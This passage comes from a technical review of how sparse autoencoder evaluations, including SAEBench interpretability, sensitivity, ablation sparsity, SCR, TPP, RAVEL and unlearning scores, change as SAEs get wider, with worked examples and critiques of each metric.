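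A companion test avoids this problem by considering strength as well. Gao and colleagues replaced each latent's true activations with the values that its N2G patterns predict, decoded the result, inserted it into GPT-2 small and measured the loss on the next token. If $a$ is a latent's true activation and $s$ the simulated one, they multiplied $s$ by

$$c = \frac{\mathbb{E}[sa]}{\mathbb{E}[s^2]},$$

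the factor that makes $c\,s$ as close as possible to $a$ in squared error. This penalises low precision and low recall together. Suppose a latent has the same strength whenever it fires, and its description predicts only where it fires. The scaled simulation then captures a share of the latent's total squared activation equal to precision × recall. For the description "the word stop", that share is 10%. The best factor is only a tenth of the true strength, so the simulated latent contributes a little on every "stop" and far too little on "don't stop".

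Wider and sparser SAEs gave a lower loss on this test, and the N2G descriptions explained more of GPT-2 small than a table of word pairs would. Part of the improvement with width comes from better reconstruction of the activations, which a wider SAE achieves even before its latents are replaced. N2G also works better on the latents that splitting produces, because its patterns can express only simple token sequences, which describe a latent for one word or phrase better than a latent for a topic.

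### The SAEBench score

Karvonen and colleagues base their interpretability score on detection. For each SAE, they sample 1,000 non-dead latents and collect their activations across 2 million tokens, split into 128-token sequences. GPT-4o-mini reads some of the sequences that activate a latent, with the firing tokens highlighted, and writes a description. A judge then receives the description and 14 test sequences in shuffled order: ten random sequences, the two that activate the latent most strongly, and two more sampled in proportion to how strongly they activate it. The score is the share of the 14 sequences that the judge correctly classifies as activating the latent or not.

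If the latent is silent on all ten random sequences, a judge that always answers "no" gets 10 of 14 right:

| Judge's answers | Correct | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "No" every time | 10 | 0.71 |
| Recognises only the two strongest sequences | 12 | 0.86 |
| Recognises all four, with one false alarm | 13 | 0.93 |
| All correct | 14 | 1.00 |

The useful range therefore runs from about 0.71 to 1, and a gain of 0.03 is about a tenth of it. The same judge would score 0.5 on Paulo and colleagues' balanced test, so raw scores from the two tests are not comparable.

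The ten random sequences are a weak check on precision. Suppose "stop" appears in 2% of random sequences. A judge using the description "the word stop" for the "don't stop" latent would then give about 0.2 false alarms in ten sequences. The description's expected score would be about 0.99, even though its precision in ordinary text would be 10%.

### Scores across widths

Karvonen and colleagues found that the score generally rose from 4k to 65k latents for all seven SAE designs. In the Gemma Scope width series, it kept rising up to 1M latents for both the 2B and 9B models. They show these results only as plots. Paulo and colleagues also found higher scores for SAEs with more latents. In their tests, SAE latents scored far above the language model's own neurons, even when they kept only the most active neurons on each token.

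Gao and colleagues used simulation scoring on 400 random latents in each of their GPT-2 SAEs and found it "hard to read off trends", though the scores partly distinguished the SAEs with many dense latents. The same SAEs clearly improved with width on N2G. A test that tolerates low precision gives broad descriptions nearly full credit, which leaves less room for wider SAEs to improve. Noise from scoring only 400 latents per SAE may also have hidden a modest trend.

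Part of the rise in SAEBench probably comes from how often latents fire. At an L0 of 80, the average latent fires about 2.5 times per 128 tokens in a 4k SAE and about 0.16 times in a 65k SAE. A few very common latents raise these averages, but a random sequence is still much more likely to activate a latent from the narrow SAE. Many of those firings will be weak and hard to predict from a description based mainly on strong ones. The judge has to recognise these weak cases if the benchmark counts them as active, and loses a point for correctly answering "yes" if it counts them as inactive. Either way, the test is harder for common latents, which make up a larger share of a narrow SAE.

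A latent that never fires in the sampled text cannot get a description, so the average score for a wide SAE may cover a smaller part of its dictionary. Paulo and colleagues found that in an SAE with 131k latents for Gemma 2 9B, 30% of latents fired no more than 200 times in 10 million tokens of web text, and 15% never fired. In the 16k SAE, only around 10% fired fewer than 200 times. On text closer to the SAE's training data, the 131k figures fell to 15% and 1%, which suggests that the wider SAE had learned more latents specific to that data.

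### Random models and noisy scores

SAEs trained on a language model with random weights can also have describable latents. Heap and colleagues reported this using fuzzing, and Karvonen and colleagues later repeated the comparison with their own detection-based score. In the SAEs from their probing control, those for the trained Pythia-1B scored only slightly higher than those for a copy with random weights. Both sets scored far above single entries of the activation vector, which Karvonen and colleagues call a weak baseline.

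A random model's activations still carry information about words, so its SAE can learn latents for particular words, which are easy to describe. A high score therefore shows that a latent fires in a regular pattern, but the pattern may come from the text rather than from anything the model computes. This matters for width because a wider dictionary has room for more word-specific latents. However, the team tested the random model at only one width, so the experiment cannot show whether its scores also rise with width.

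Scores based on a latent's effects may separate real structure from random structure better. Paulo and colleagues strengthened one latent at a time while Gemma 2 9B generated text, then measured how much the text helped a judge predict the latent's description. The scores for a trained SAE differed significantly from those for an SAE with random weights and for real latents paired with the wrong descriptions. These results don't contradict the Pythia results, because this control randomises the SAE and the Pythia control randomises the language model.

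The choice of pipeline adds further uncertainty. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored latents from two open language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, using four methods, including detection, fuzzing and simulation. They varied the text corpus, the random draw of examples, the model that wrote the descriptions and the descriptions' wording. Together these choices explained more of the variation in scores than the SAE design did, for every method and both models. Detection was the most stable method, and its average on Pythia ranged only from 0.655 to 0.688 across four corpora.

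Scores for individual latents were much less reliable. When the researchers drew new examples from the same corpus, stable differences between latents accounted for only 18% of the variance in detection scores on Pythia and 7% on Apertus. The ten highest-scoring latents on one draw overlapped with the ten highest on another about as much as expected by chance.

These results weaken comparisons of single latents more than they weaken the width trend. Karvonen and colleagues used one pipeline for all SAEs and averaged over 1,000 latents each. If scores typically vary by 0.1 between latents, the standard error of such an average is only about 0.003. Comparing a narrow SAE from one paper with a wide one from another is much harder, because a different corpus or judge could itself create a gap in scores. van der Ben and colleagues compared designs, not widths, so their results do not show how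 large the effect of width is relative to the effect of these choices.

### Why scores can rise while absorption gets worse

An SAE might have a latent for days of the week. In a wider SAE, a new latent for "Friday" can also represent the days-of-the-week direction, so the general latent no longer fires on that word. A describer that reads the general latent's examples, with Monday, Tuesday and so on, still writes "days of the week". As a detector of days of the week, the latent has lost about a seventh of its recall.

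The SAEBench score hardly changes. The four active test sequences all come from texts on which the latent fires, so only the ten random sequences can reveal the gap. If 1% of random sequences mention Friday and no other day, the judge would wrongly expect the latent to fire on an average of 0.1 of the ten, lowering the score by 0.7 percentage points. The new "Friday" latent has a simple description and should score close to 1.

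The average score over latents can rise as an SAE gets wider even if no existing latent becomes easier to describe. Suppose a narrow SAE has 10 general latents with an average score of 0.85, and a wider one keeps them and adds 30 specific latents with an average of 0.95. The overall average rises to 0.925. Every latent counts equally, whether it fires on one token in a hundred or one in a million, so a large number of specific latents dominates the average.

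N2G has a similar weakness. Its patterns for the weekday latent would list each day except Friday, and a list of individual days fits a latent with a gap just as well as one without.

None of these tests examines a latent's decoder direction either. In the simplest case of feature hedging, a latent fires on the same inputs whether or not its decoder mixes in a second concept, so its description would score the same. The score measures how regular a latent's firing pattern is, so a latent can score well and still add the wrong direction to the reconstruction.

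But some of the gain with width is probably real. If a narrow SAE uses one latent for several unrelated patterns, no short description fits it well, and separate latents for each pattern are easier to understand. An average score cannot separate the rise due to such improvements from the rise due to splitting concepts that the narrow SAE already represented well.

### Measuring how often a latent misses similar texts

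Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested for gaps directly. They define a latent's sensitivity as the probability that it fires on texts similar to those that activate it. For each latent, they proceed as follows:

1. Search 2 million tokens and collect 15 excerpts on which the latent fires. Ten are the strongest, and five are a sample weighted by strength. Each excerpt includes up to ten tokens before and after the firing token.
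2. Give the excerpts to GPT-4.1-mini and ask for ten new texts that share their common traits and vary in the same ways.
3. Run the new texts through the language model and the SAE. The sensitivity score is the share on which the latent fires.

The researchers do not write a description at any stage. If a latent failed to fire on texts based on a description, either the latent or the description could be at fault. In early experiments, adding automatic descriptions to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the latent. The researchers think some descriptions were too general, as in the "stop" example.

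The method depends on the new texts being close enough to the originals. The team checked this with a blinded rating of 102 texts, for latents whose descriptions scored at least 0.9. Raters judged 79% of the generated texts that failed to activate a latent to be indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of the real examples themselves. Only one of the 62 failed texts seemed unrelated. The study was small, and at least one of the researchers did some of the rating, but it suggests that most failures are real cases of a latent not firing where it should. A few may have occurred because the generated texts were too short, since failures were more common when only a few tokens came before the point where the latent should have fired.

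In a Gemma Scope SAE with 1M latents and an L0 of 107, on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, sensitivity correlated only weakly (0.24) with the SAEBench interpretability score. Of 1,347 latents with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (about 6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, meaning they failed to activate on at least half of the similar texts. Of those 82, 23 had a sensitivity of 0.2 or less. The interpretability score is noisy because it is based on 14 answers, so the correlation would probably be higher with a more precise score. When Tian and colleagues inspected latents with high sensitivity and low interpretability scores, most looked interpretable.

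Average sensitivity fell with width across 29 Gemma Scope SAEs on the same layer, with widths from 65k to 1M and L0 from 20 to 200. Depending on L0, it was 0.92 to 0.94 at 65k latents and 0.85 to 0.87 at 1M, so the share of similar texts that a latent missed roughly doubled, from 6–8% to 13–15%. These SAEs' interpretability scores rose over the same range of widths. Sensitivity also fell between 4k and 65k latents for all seven SAEBench designs, including Matryoshka SAEs, on both Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M at an L0 of about 80.

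Wider SAEs have rarer latents, which could have explained the decline, but sensitivity still fell with width after the researchers reweighted the latents so that every SAE had the same distribution of firing frequencies. This also makes undertraining an unlikely main cause. Gemma Scope's 1M SAEs were trained on twice as many tokens as its 65k ones, so a latent with a given frequency fired about twice as many times during their training.

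Filtering has a larger influence on the result. The team excluded latents with fewer than 15 examples and those that fired on less than 90% of their own excerpts once the surrounding text was cut. This removed 51% of the latents under study at 65k and 79% at 1M, so the averages for the widest SAEs describe only about a fifth of the latents tested, the more common ones that need little context. The decline held at every cut-off the team tried. The filter may even make the widest SAEs look better than they are, since it removes many latents that would have failed on short texts.

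The evidence for a decline is less certain for the smaller SAEs than for Gemma Scope. An appendix table lists the average sensitivity of the SAEBench SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, after filtering, as 0.984 at 4k, 0.982 at 16k and about 0.98 at 65k, which is nearly flat, but the plotted results at an L0 of about 80 show a decline for every design. The table may instead give the rate at which latents fire on their own shortened excerpts, since a 90% filter would push that rate to about 0.98 at any width.

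Sensitivity is different from coverage of a human concept. A latent that covers only legal French can score 1 while missing most French text, because the new texts for it will also be legal French. Splitting alone should therefore not lower sensitivity, but irregular gaps should. The weekday latent that skips "Friday" would score about 0.86 if the new texts used all seven days equally often. However, GPT-4.1-mini is instructed not to add kinds of variation that the examples lack, so it may avoid some of the missing cases, which would hide part of the gap.

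Tian and colleagues regard absorption as one cause of low sensitivity. They did not check whether a more specific latent fired on the texts that a general latent missed, so it is unknown how much of the decline is due to absorption.

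## Ablation tests: how far a latent's effects spread and whether concepts can be removed

Ablation tests measure a latent's effects, whereas sparse probing and interpretability scores depend on when it fires. A researcher sets one or more latents to zero, decodes the result, and measures how the language model's predictions change, or how the output of a classifier that reads the model's activations changes. If latents correspond to the model's own features, zeroing one should change a limited set of predictions, and zeroing the latents for one concept should leave other concepts intact.

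Wider SAEs generally did better on one ablation test and worse on another. Gao and colleagues measured how widely a single latent's effects spread, and reported that these effects are generally more concentrated in wider SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues measured how cleanly a small group of latents can remove a concept, and most of their wider SAEs did worse.

### Ablation sparsity

If a language model's computations are sparse, a natural feature should affect few of the model's predictions, just as it is active on few tokens. Gao and colleagues turned this idea into a measure and applied it to their GPT-2 SAEs:

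1. Take one token and compute its latents.
2. Set one latent to zero, run the rest of GPT-2, and record how much each logit changes. GPT-2 has 50,257 possible next tokens, so each position gives 50,257 numbers.
3. Subtract the median change at that position, because adding the same amount to every logit does not affect the predicted probabilities.
4. Do this for 16 positions, at the ablated token or later, and join the results into one vector $v$ with $50{,}257 \times 16 = 804{,}112$ entries.
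5. Compute

$$\text{ablation sparsity} = \frac{1}{V\,T}\left(\frac{\lVert v\rVert_1}{\lVert v\rVert_2}\right)^2,$$

where $V = 50{,}257$, $T = 16$, $\lVert v\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values in $v$, and $\lVert v\rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of their squares. Lower values mean sparser effects.

The squared ratio is an effective number of affected entries. If $m$ entries change by the same amount $c$ and the rest do not change, the squared ratio equals $(mc)^2/(mc^2) = m$. Dividing by $VT$ gives the effective share of all entries affected. If the changes are drawn at random from a normal distribution, this share is $2/\pi$, or about 64%.

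Zeroing a single entry of GPT-2's activation vector gave about 60%, so its effects were almost as diffuse as random noise. Zeroing an SAE latent gave 10% to 14%, which is a large improvement but still about 80,000 to 113,000 of the 804,112 entries, or 5,000 to 7,000 possible next tokens at each position.

Those numbers make the effects look more diffuse than they would to a person, because many tiny changes can outweigh a few large ones. Suppose zeroing a latent changes ten entries by 10 each and 800,000 others by 0.01 each. A person would probably describe this as an effect on ten tokens, but the sum of absolute values is 8,100 and the sum of squares is 1,080, so the effective number of changed entries is 8,100²/1,080, or about 61,000, which is 7.6% of the total. Gao and colleagues also looked at individual cases and found that the effects of ablation were often interpretable.

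Effects became sparser as the number of active latents, $k$, rose, until the trend reversed at $k = 512$, as other trends in the grid do. Gao and colleagues report that increasing the total number of latents generally improves this measure and their others, but they show the improvement as shades on a grid, without tabulated values. Since the latents' scores lie between 10% and 14%, the gain from width is probably small compared with the gap between latents and single activation entries.

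A wider SAE can score better on this test without representing the model's features more faithfully. A latent for French text in general should affect the logits of thousands of words, while a latent for one French phrase should affect far fewer. Splitting the general latent into many phrase latents would therefore lower the average number of words affected, even if the model uses the general feature. Composite latents could raise the average, since zeroing a latent that combines scientists, Germany and fame may change predictions about all three.

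The measure also ignores the size of an effect. Doubling every entry of $v$ leaves the ratio unchanged, so a latent that has little effect on GPT-2 can score as well as one that has a large effect. Because the procedure zeroes one latent at a time, it does not show whether other latents carry the same concept, which a researcher needs to know to remove that concept.

### Spurious correlation removal

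*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024) introduced two tests of concept removal, which SAEBench later adopted. Both build on SHIFT, a method by Marks and colleagues in which a person inspects the latents that influence a classifier and deletes those that are irrelevant to its task. One of them, spurious correlation removal (SCR), replaces the person with an automatic rule.

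One of the tasks uses short biographies of professors and nurses, labelled by profession and gender. The steps are as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier on a biased set that contains only male professors and female nurses. Profession and gender always agree in this set, so the classifier learns to use both.
2. Train a separate linear probe to detect gender, and score each latent by how much it contributes to that probe's output.
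3. Set the $N$ latents with the largest scores, positive or negative, to zero.
4. Test the biased classifier on a balanced set with all four combinations of profession and gender, and record how often it gets the profession right.

The score in step 2 is

$$I = (d \cdot P)\,(\bar a_{\text{pos}} - \bar a_{\text{neg}}),$$

where $d$ is the latent's decoder direction, $P$ is the probe's weight vector, and $\bar a_{\text{pos}}$ and $\bar a_{\text{neg}}$ are the latent's average activations on texts with and without the concept. The first factor is how far one unit of the latent moves the probe's output. The second is how much more strongly the latent fires when the concept is present. A latent that fires equally on both kinds of text gets a score of zero, however well its direction matches the probe.

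The final result compares three accuracies on the balanced set:

$$S_{\text{SCR}} = \frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}}.$$

Here $A_{\text{base}}$ is the accuracy of the biased classifier before ablation, $A_{\text{abl}}$ is its accuracy afterwards, and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on the profession. If ablation raises the biased classifier's accuracy from 60% to 81%, and the directly trained classifier reaches 95%, the score is $0.21/0.35 = 0.6$. The score is high only if the zeroed latents hold most of the gender signal and little of the profession signal.

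As in the ablations of first-letter latents, the researchers add the SAE's reconstruction error back, so any part of the gender signal that the SAE failed to reconstruct remains. This should slightly favour wider SAEs, because they have smaller errors.

The automatic rule could pick latents that a person would not associate with gender. To check this, the 2024 team had a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judge whether each latent was related to the concept. SCR scores with and without filtering by its judgments had a correlation of 0.81. The judge agreed only moderately with human labels, scoring 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. SAEBench leaves out the judge, which saves money and avoids the judge's biases.

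SAEBench runs SCR on eight pairs of classes. Four are pairs of professions, where the unwanted signal is gender, and four are pairs of Amazon product categories, where it is sentiment. Every SCR score therefore depends on how an SAE represents just two concepts, gender and sentiment. Both are common and general, and wide SAEs are most likely to split concepts like these.

### Targeted probe perturbation

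Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) works with any texts sorted into classes, whereas SCR needs texts with two labels that a researcher can make agree. TPP trains one probe per class and picks the latents that contribute most to each probe, using the same attribution score as SCR but keeping only latents that push toward the class. It then zeroes the latents for one class at a time and measures the accuracy of every probe.

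If $A_j$ is the original accuracy of the probe for class $j$, and $A_{i,j}$ is its accuracy after the researchers zero the latents for class $i$, then

$$S_{\text{TPP}} = \operatorname*{mean}_{i=j}\,(A_j - A_{i,j}) \;-\; \operatorname*{mean}_{i\neq j}\,(A_j - A_{i,j}).$$

The first term is the average damage to the intended probe and the second is the average damage to the others. (In print, Karvonen and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, which would make a successful removal negative, but they describe high scores as good.)

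SAEBench uses five professions, including accountant and dentist, and five Amazon product categories. Each set gives five measurements of intended damage and 20 of unintended damage. If each probe starts at 90% accuracy, and zeroing a class's latents lowers its own probe to 70% and the others by 3 points on average, the TPP score is $0.20 - 0.03 = 0.17$.

A single TPP score does not show what went wrong. If a wider SAE scores 0.07, the intended probe may have lost only 8 points and the others 1, because most of the concept remained in latents that were not zeroed. Or the intended probe may have lost 20 points and the others 13, because the zeroed latents also carried other concepts. The first is a failure of what Karvonen and colleagues call completeness, and the second is a failure of isolation. Splitting mainly reduces completeness, while composite latents mainly reduce isolation.

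Oddly, in the Pythia-1B control, SAEs for the copy with random weights scored higher on TPP than those for the trained model. Karvonen and colleagues do not consider the difference meaningful, because TPP measures changes in probe accuracy and the probes for the random model start from a much lower accuracy. This problem should not affect comparisons of width within one language model, where every SAE is tested with the same probes.

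### Scores as SAEs get wider

Karvonen and colleagues found that SCR and TPP scores both got worse between 16k and 1M latents in the Gemma Scope width series, on both the 2B and 9B models. Scores for loss recovered and interpretability improved over the same range.

In SAEBench's own suite, SCR scores fell for most designs as width grew from 4k to 65k latents, but generally rose for Matryoshka SAEs. These scores are for zeroing 20 latents, a number Karvonen and colleagues chose because a person could inspect that many by hand. They published the scores for both sets of SAEs as plots, so the sizes of the declines are uncertain.

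Leask and colleagues ran TPP on their eight GPT-2 SAEs, using two datasets and zeroing up to 50 latents. Scores generally fell as width increased, though not at every step. The SAEs all have a similar L0, so sparsity differences probably explain little of the trend. There is only one SAE at each width, so the exceptions could be noise. The printed formula has the same reversed sign as in SAEBench, so reading lower scores as worse relies on the paper's description of the plotted score as an accuracy.

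TPP probably declines with width in ordinary SAEs, since it did so both in L1-penalty SAEs on GPT-2 and in JumpReLU SAEs on Gemma. The evidence on SCR comes from one team and one family of language models.

### Whether the number of zeroed latents explains the decline

The simplest explanation is that the tests zero the same number of latents in every SAE, which is a larger share of a smaller SAE. Twenty latents are 0.49% of an SAE with 4,096 latents but 0.03% of one with 65,536. Karvonen and colleagues gave this explanation in SAEBench's first release, in December 2024.

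The number of latents that share the concept the researcher wants to remove matters more than the fraction of the dictionary zeroed. At an L0 of 80, about 80 latents fire on each token in both SAEs, and zeroing an inactive latent does nothing.

The attribution score makes this easy to calculate. Because the gender probe is linear, the difference between its average outputs for the two genders is the sum of all latents' scores, plus a contribution from the reconstruction error. Zeroing a group of latents reduces the difference by the sum of their scores. Suppose a narrow SAE spreads the gender signal evenly over 10 latents and a wide one over 60:

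| Latents zeroed | Signal removed, narrow SAE | Signal removed, wide SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 8% |
| 20 | 100% | 33% |
| 60 | 100% | 100% |

If splitting is the only problem, the wide SAE should catch up once the researcher zeroes enough latents.

An earlier experiment shows that a simple concept can need many latents. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". The correct completion is the name that appears only once. The researchers labelled each prompt with the repeated name, the other name, and the order of the names, then built a reference dictionary by averaging GPT-2's activations over prompts with the same label. Swapping one direction in this dictionary for another was enough to edit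 any of the three attributes, and the edited model agreed with the ideal edit more than 80% of the time.

SAEs trained on ordinary web text did much worse. The researchers often had to change 32 or more latents to get a statistically significant effect, and these edits sometimes replaced nearly everything the SAE had reconstructed. SAEs trained only on the task's sentences needed fewer changes, but they tended to split yes-or-no attributes into many latents with no clear meaning. A single direction in the reference dictionary was enough, so GPT-2's own representation does not seem to require so many latents. However, Makelov and colleagues did not tune their SAEs exhaustively, and their comparison does not isolate the effect of width.

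To test whether SCR declines because the number of zeroed latents is fixed, Karvonen and colleagues compared SAEs with 16k and 65k latents when zeroing 5, 10, 20, 50, 100 and 500 latents. Most designs still did worse at 65k. Zeroing 500 latents removes 0.76% of the 65k SAE's latents, a larger share than zeroing 20 in the 4k SAE. The researchers concluded that splitting or absorption may prevent wider SAEs from isolating concepts.

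This is good evidence that the fixed budget is not the whole explanation, but it could still be part of it. The comparison gives both SAEs the same number of latents. A more direct test would give the 65k SAE four times as many, for example 80 against 20, and check whether the scores match. Karvonen and colleagues warn that the ranking of the designs is stable only between 5 and 50 latents and breaks down at 500.

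In TopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, narrow SAEs were clearly better at low L0 when the number of zeroed latents was fixed. In December 2024, Karvonen and colleagues instead took each SAE's best score from zeroing 10, 50, 100 or 500 latents, and saw no clear advantage for wider SAEs. They did not describe a clear advantage for narrow ones either, which suggests that zeroing more latents recovers some of what a wide SAE loses.

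The two analyses are compatible, because the narrow SAE can score higher at every equal budget even if the wide one nearly catches up at its own best setting. The team also trained a new set of SAEs between the two releases, which may explain some of the difference. The fixed-budget result is more relevant to someone using SHIFT by hand, because if a wide SAE needs 500 latents to match what a narrow one does with 50, that person has ten times as many to inspect.

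No one has established how many latents a test should zero. In the 2024 paper that introduced SCR and TPP, Karvonen and colleagues raised the number until the SAEs' scores differed significantly, and they had to zero more latents for larger language models. They note that there is no obvious number of latents that a good SAE should use for a concept.

### Why a larger budget may not be enough

Zeroing more latents helps when a concept is spread over many latents, but only if those latents don't also represent something else. Suppose a wide SAE has a latent for "actress" that contributes both the direction for women and the direction for acting. To remove gender completely, a researcher has to zero this latent, which also removes part of the profession. A narrower SAE might represent the same word with one latent for women and one for actors, so the researcher could zero only the first.

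Absorption produces latents of this kind, and if wider SAEs have more of them, that would explain why the decline persists at larger budgets. This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed, because SCR and TPP do not show which latents caused the damage.

Ablating many latents at once can also cause side effects. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) measured the ratio of intended to unintended effects as the number of zeroed latents grew from 2 to 500. In a standard SAE, the ratio fell from 5.6 to 1.4, so at 500 latents the unintended effect was about 70% as large as the intended one. In a new type of SAE that scores latents by cosine similarity, the ratio rose from 8.4 to 21.8. The two SAEs had similar intended effects at 500 latents, so the difference in their ratios there came from the side effects.

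The paper attributes the standard SAE's side effects to latents that depend on the length of the activation vector, which the new type does not learn. This experiment varied the number of zeroed latents and the SAE design, not the width, but it shows why that number cannot simply grow in proportion to the dictionary. Zeroing enough latents to remove a split concept from a wide SAE may damage much else, and SCR would measure only the damage to the profession signal.

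### A disagreement about ReLU SAEs

In the main text of the SAEBench paper, Karvonen and colleagues write that Matryoshka is the only design that gets better at separating concepts as it gets wider, and that designs without a hierarchy still do worse across the range of budgets. But in the caption to the plot of those budgets, which shows the change in SCR from 16k to 65k latents, they list both ReLU and Matryoshka SAEs as improving.

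The two statements cannot both be right for SCR, since ReLU SAEs have no hierarchy. The main text also relies on averages over SAEs with an L0 between 40 and 200, and on widths from 4k to 65k. A ReLU SAE could get worse from 4k to 16k and then recover somewhat, which would explain why the averaged results differ from the budget plot, but not the researchers' sentence about the budget plot itself.

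ReLU SAEs had the lowest SCR scores of the seven designs and Matryoshka SAEs the highest, so their improvements with width mean different things. A low score leaves more room for improvement, and a wide ReLU SAE may still remove concepts less cleanly than a narrow SAE of another design. Even so, the caption weakens the claim that only nested training avoids the decline. In both descriptions, SCR got worse with width in most designs.

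### Editing facts with RAVEL

SCR and TPP measure how an ablation affects linear classifiers, which takes little compute because the language model does not have to generate anything. RAVEL, a benchmark by Huang and colleagues that SAEBench adapts, tests whether an edit changes the model's own answers. For example, a researcher might try to make Gemma treat Paris as a city in Japan while it still answers that people there speak French.

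The researchers encode the tokens "Paris" and "Tokyo" with the SAE and train a mask that selects which latents to copy from Tokyo to Paris. They decode the edited latents, insert the result into the model, and have the model complete the prompts. The cause score measures how often the intended attribute changes, and the isolation score measures how often the other attributes stay the same. The final score is the average of the two.

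The entities in SAEBench are cities, with their country, continent and language, and Nobel Prize winners, with their country of birth, field and gender. Training the mask uses 7,000 examples, half for each goal, and scoring uses 3,000 others. As an upper reference point, Karvonen and colleagues also trained a method that learns its own directions as well as the mask, which scored 0.87.

RAVEL could help test whether the fixed budget of 20 latents explains why wider SAEs do worse, because its mask can select any number of latents. If wider SAEs also did worse on RAVEL, the budget would be an unlikely cause. However, the written results for RAVEL cover only sparsity and SAE design. Scores generally rose with L0, and Matryoshka SAEs did best among SAEs with 65k latents and an L0 between 40 and 200.

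A width trend in RAVEL would also be harder to interpret than one in SCR. The researchers leave out the reconstruction error because adding it back often lowered the final score by about 0.02. The model works from the SAE's reconstruction alone, so a wider SAE may score higher simply because it reconstructs the activation better.

### Unlearning

SAEBench's unlearning test, which follows a method by Farrell and colleagues, measures whether an SAE can suppress dangerous knowledge in a language model. The researchers use WMDP-bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, and a collection of related texts. The test works in four steps:

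1. Discard every latent that fires on more than a small share of tokens (0.1% or 1%) in ordinary Wikipedia text.
2. Among the rest, pick the 10 or 20 that fire most often on the biology texts.
3. Whenever one of these latents fires, set it to a large negative value. The test tries four sizes, from 25 to 200.
4. Measure accuracy on WMDP-bio and on unrelated questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, such as questions on geography and American history.

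This gives 16 combinations of settings. The researchers discard those that lower accuracy on the unrelated questions to 99% or less, and keep the lowest accuracy on WMDP-bio among the rest. They count only questions that the unedited model answers correctly regardless of the order of the options, which reduces noise from guessing.

Setting latents to negative values makes this test easier to pass than zeroing them. If a wide SAE splits the knowledge over 50 latents, zeroing 20 leaves the other 30 in place, but pushing strongly in the opposite direction along a few of the 50 may still disrupt the answers. Karvonen and colleagues give this as a reason for using zeroing in SCR and TPP, since only zeroing requires finding all the latents for a concept.

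Width may also affect which latents pass the filter. A narrow SAE might have a general biology latent that fires too often on Wikipedia to pass, while a wider SAE might have a latent for laboratory work with viruses that fires rarely enough. But the wider SAE could also have more of these specific latents than the limit of 20 allows.

In the Gemma Scope results, unlearning worked best at earlier layers. At the last layer tested in each model (19 in the 2B model and 31 in the 9B model), scores were near zero at every width. Karvonen and colleagues describe no consistent trend with width at the other layers. The scores also depend on a single subject, because Gemma-2-2B could answer only one of the existing unlearning test sets reasonably well. Taking the best of 16 settings may add noise, since an SAE can score higher because of one lucky combination.

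## How sparsity, training budget and model change the width trend

Widening an SAE usually makes each latent fire more rarely and get less training. More latents may also die, and the best L0 may shift. Any of these changes can produce a trend that looks like an effect of width, or hide a real effect.

### Sparsity

SAEBench's main plot of width averages results over SAEs with L0 from 40 to 200, so the averages can change with width even if width itself has no effect. Suppose a penalty-based design reaches L0 values of 42, 85 and 170 at 4k latents, and 38, 78 and 155 at 65k. The sparsest 65k SAE is left out because its L0 is below 40, so the average L0 is 99 at 4k and 117 at 65k. Absorption declines as L0 rises, so the wider SAEs would seem to absorb less. Karvonen and colleagues mention the uneven L0 values as a reason not to compare designs on this plot. Their other plot shows the L0 levels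 separately instead of averaging over them.

L0 affects most of the scores by itself, often in the same direction as width:

| Measure | L0 rises, width fixed | Width grows, L0 fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Improves | Improves |
| Interpretability score | Tends to fall | Rises |
| Absorption | Declines | Increases |
| TPP | Improves, even above 400 | Gets worse |
| SCR | Often best at a moderate L0 | Gets worse in most designs |
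| Sparse probing | Often best at a moderate L0 | Small or mixed changes |

For interpretability, absorption and TPP, widening an SAE has the same effect as lowering its L0. Both make latents fire less often, since the average latent fires on a fraction L0/$n$ of tokens, where $n$ is the number of latents. At an L0 of 80, that fraction is 2% with 4,096 latents and 0.12% with 65,536. To keep it at 2%, the wider SAE would need an L0 of 1,280, more than half of Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions. A researcher comparing widths can therefore hold either L0 or the firing rate constant, but not both. Some of the apparent effect of width may come from latents firing less often. Tian and colleagues corrected for firing rate in their sensitivity test and still found a decline with width. SAEBench does not correct for it when measuring absorption or TPP.

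Holding L0 constant may also favour one width over another. Suppose 60 features are present on a token, and a narrow SAE has latents for 25 of them while a wide SAE has latents for 50. An L0 of 50 suits the wide SAE, but only 25 of the narrow SAE's active latents can match features that are present, so the other 25 must be for features that are absent. Splitting can instead reduce the number of active latents a wide SAE needs, for example when it has one latent for "blue square" where a narrow SAE uses two. The best L0 could therefore rise or fall with width.

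Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that a badly chosen L0 harms the latents themselves. If L0 is too low, the SAE mixes correlated features to improve its reconstruction, and if it is too high, training finds degenerate solutions that also mix features. They propose a way to estimate the right L0 from a trained SAE, and in language models their estimate agreed with the L0 at which sparse probing worked best. They conclude that L0 is too low in most commonly used SAEs.

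The hedging example shows how a low L0 causes mixing even when there are enough latents. Suppose feature A appears alone in 20% of inputs, B alone in 5%, and both together in 5%. The SAE has two latents but may activate only one per input. If the first latent fires with strength 1 on every input that contains A, its best direction is $A + 0.2B$, as before, because a fifth of those inputs also contain B. Adding more latents for single features would not help, because the SAE still could not activate two at once. If it could, the pure directions $A$ and $B$ would reconstruct every input exactly.

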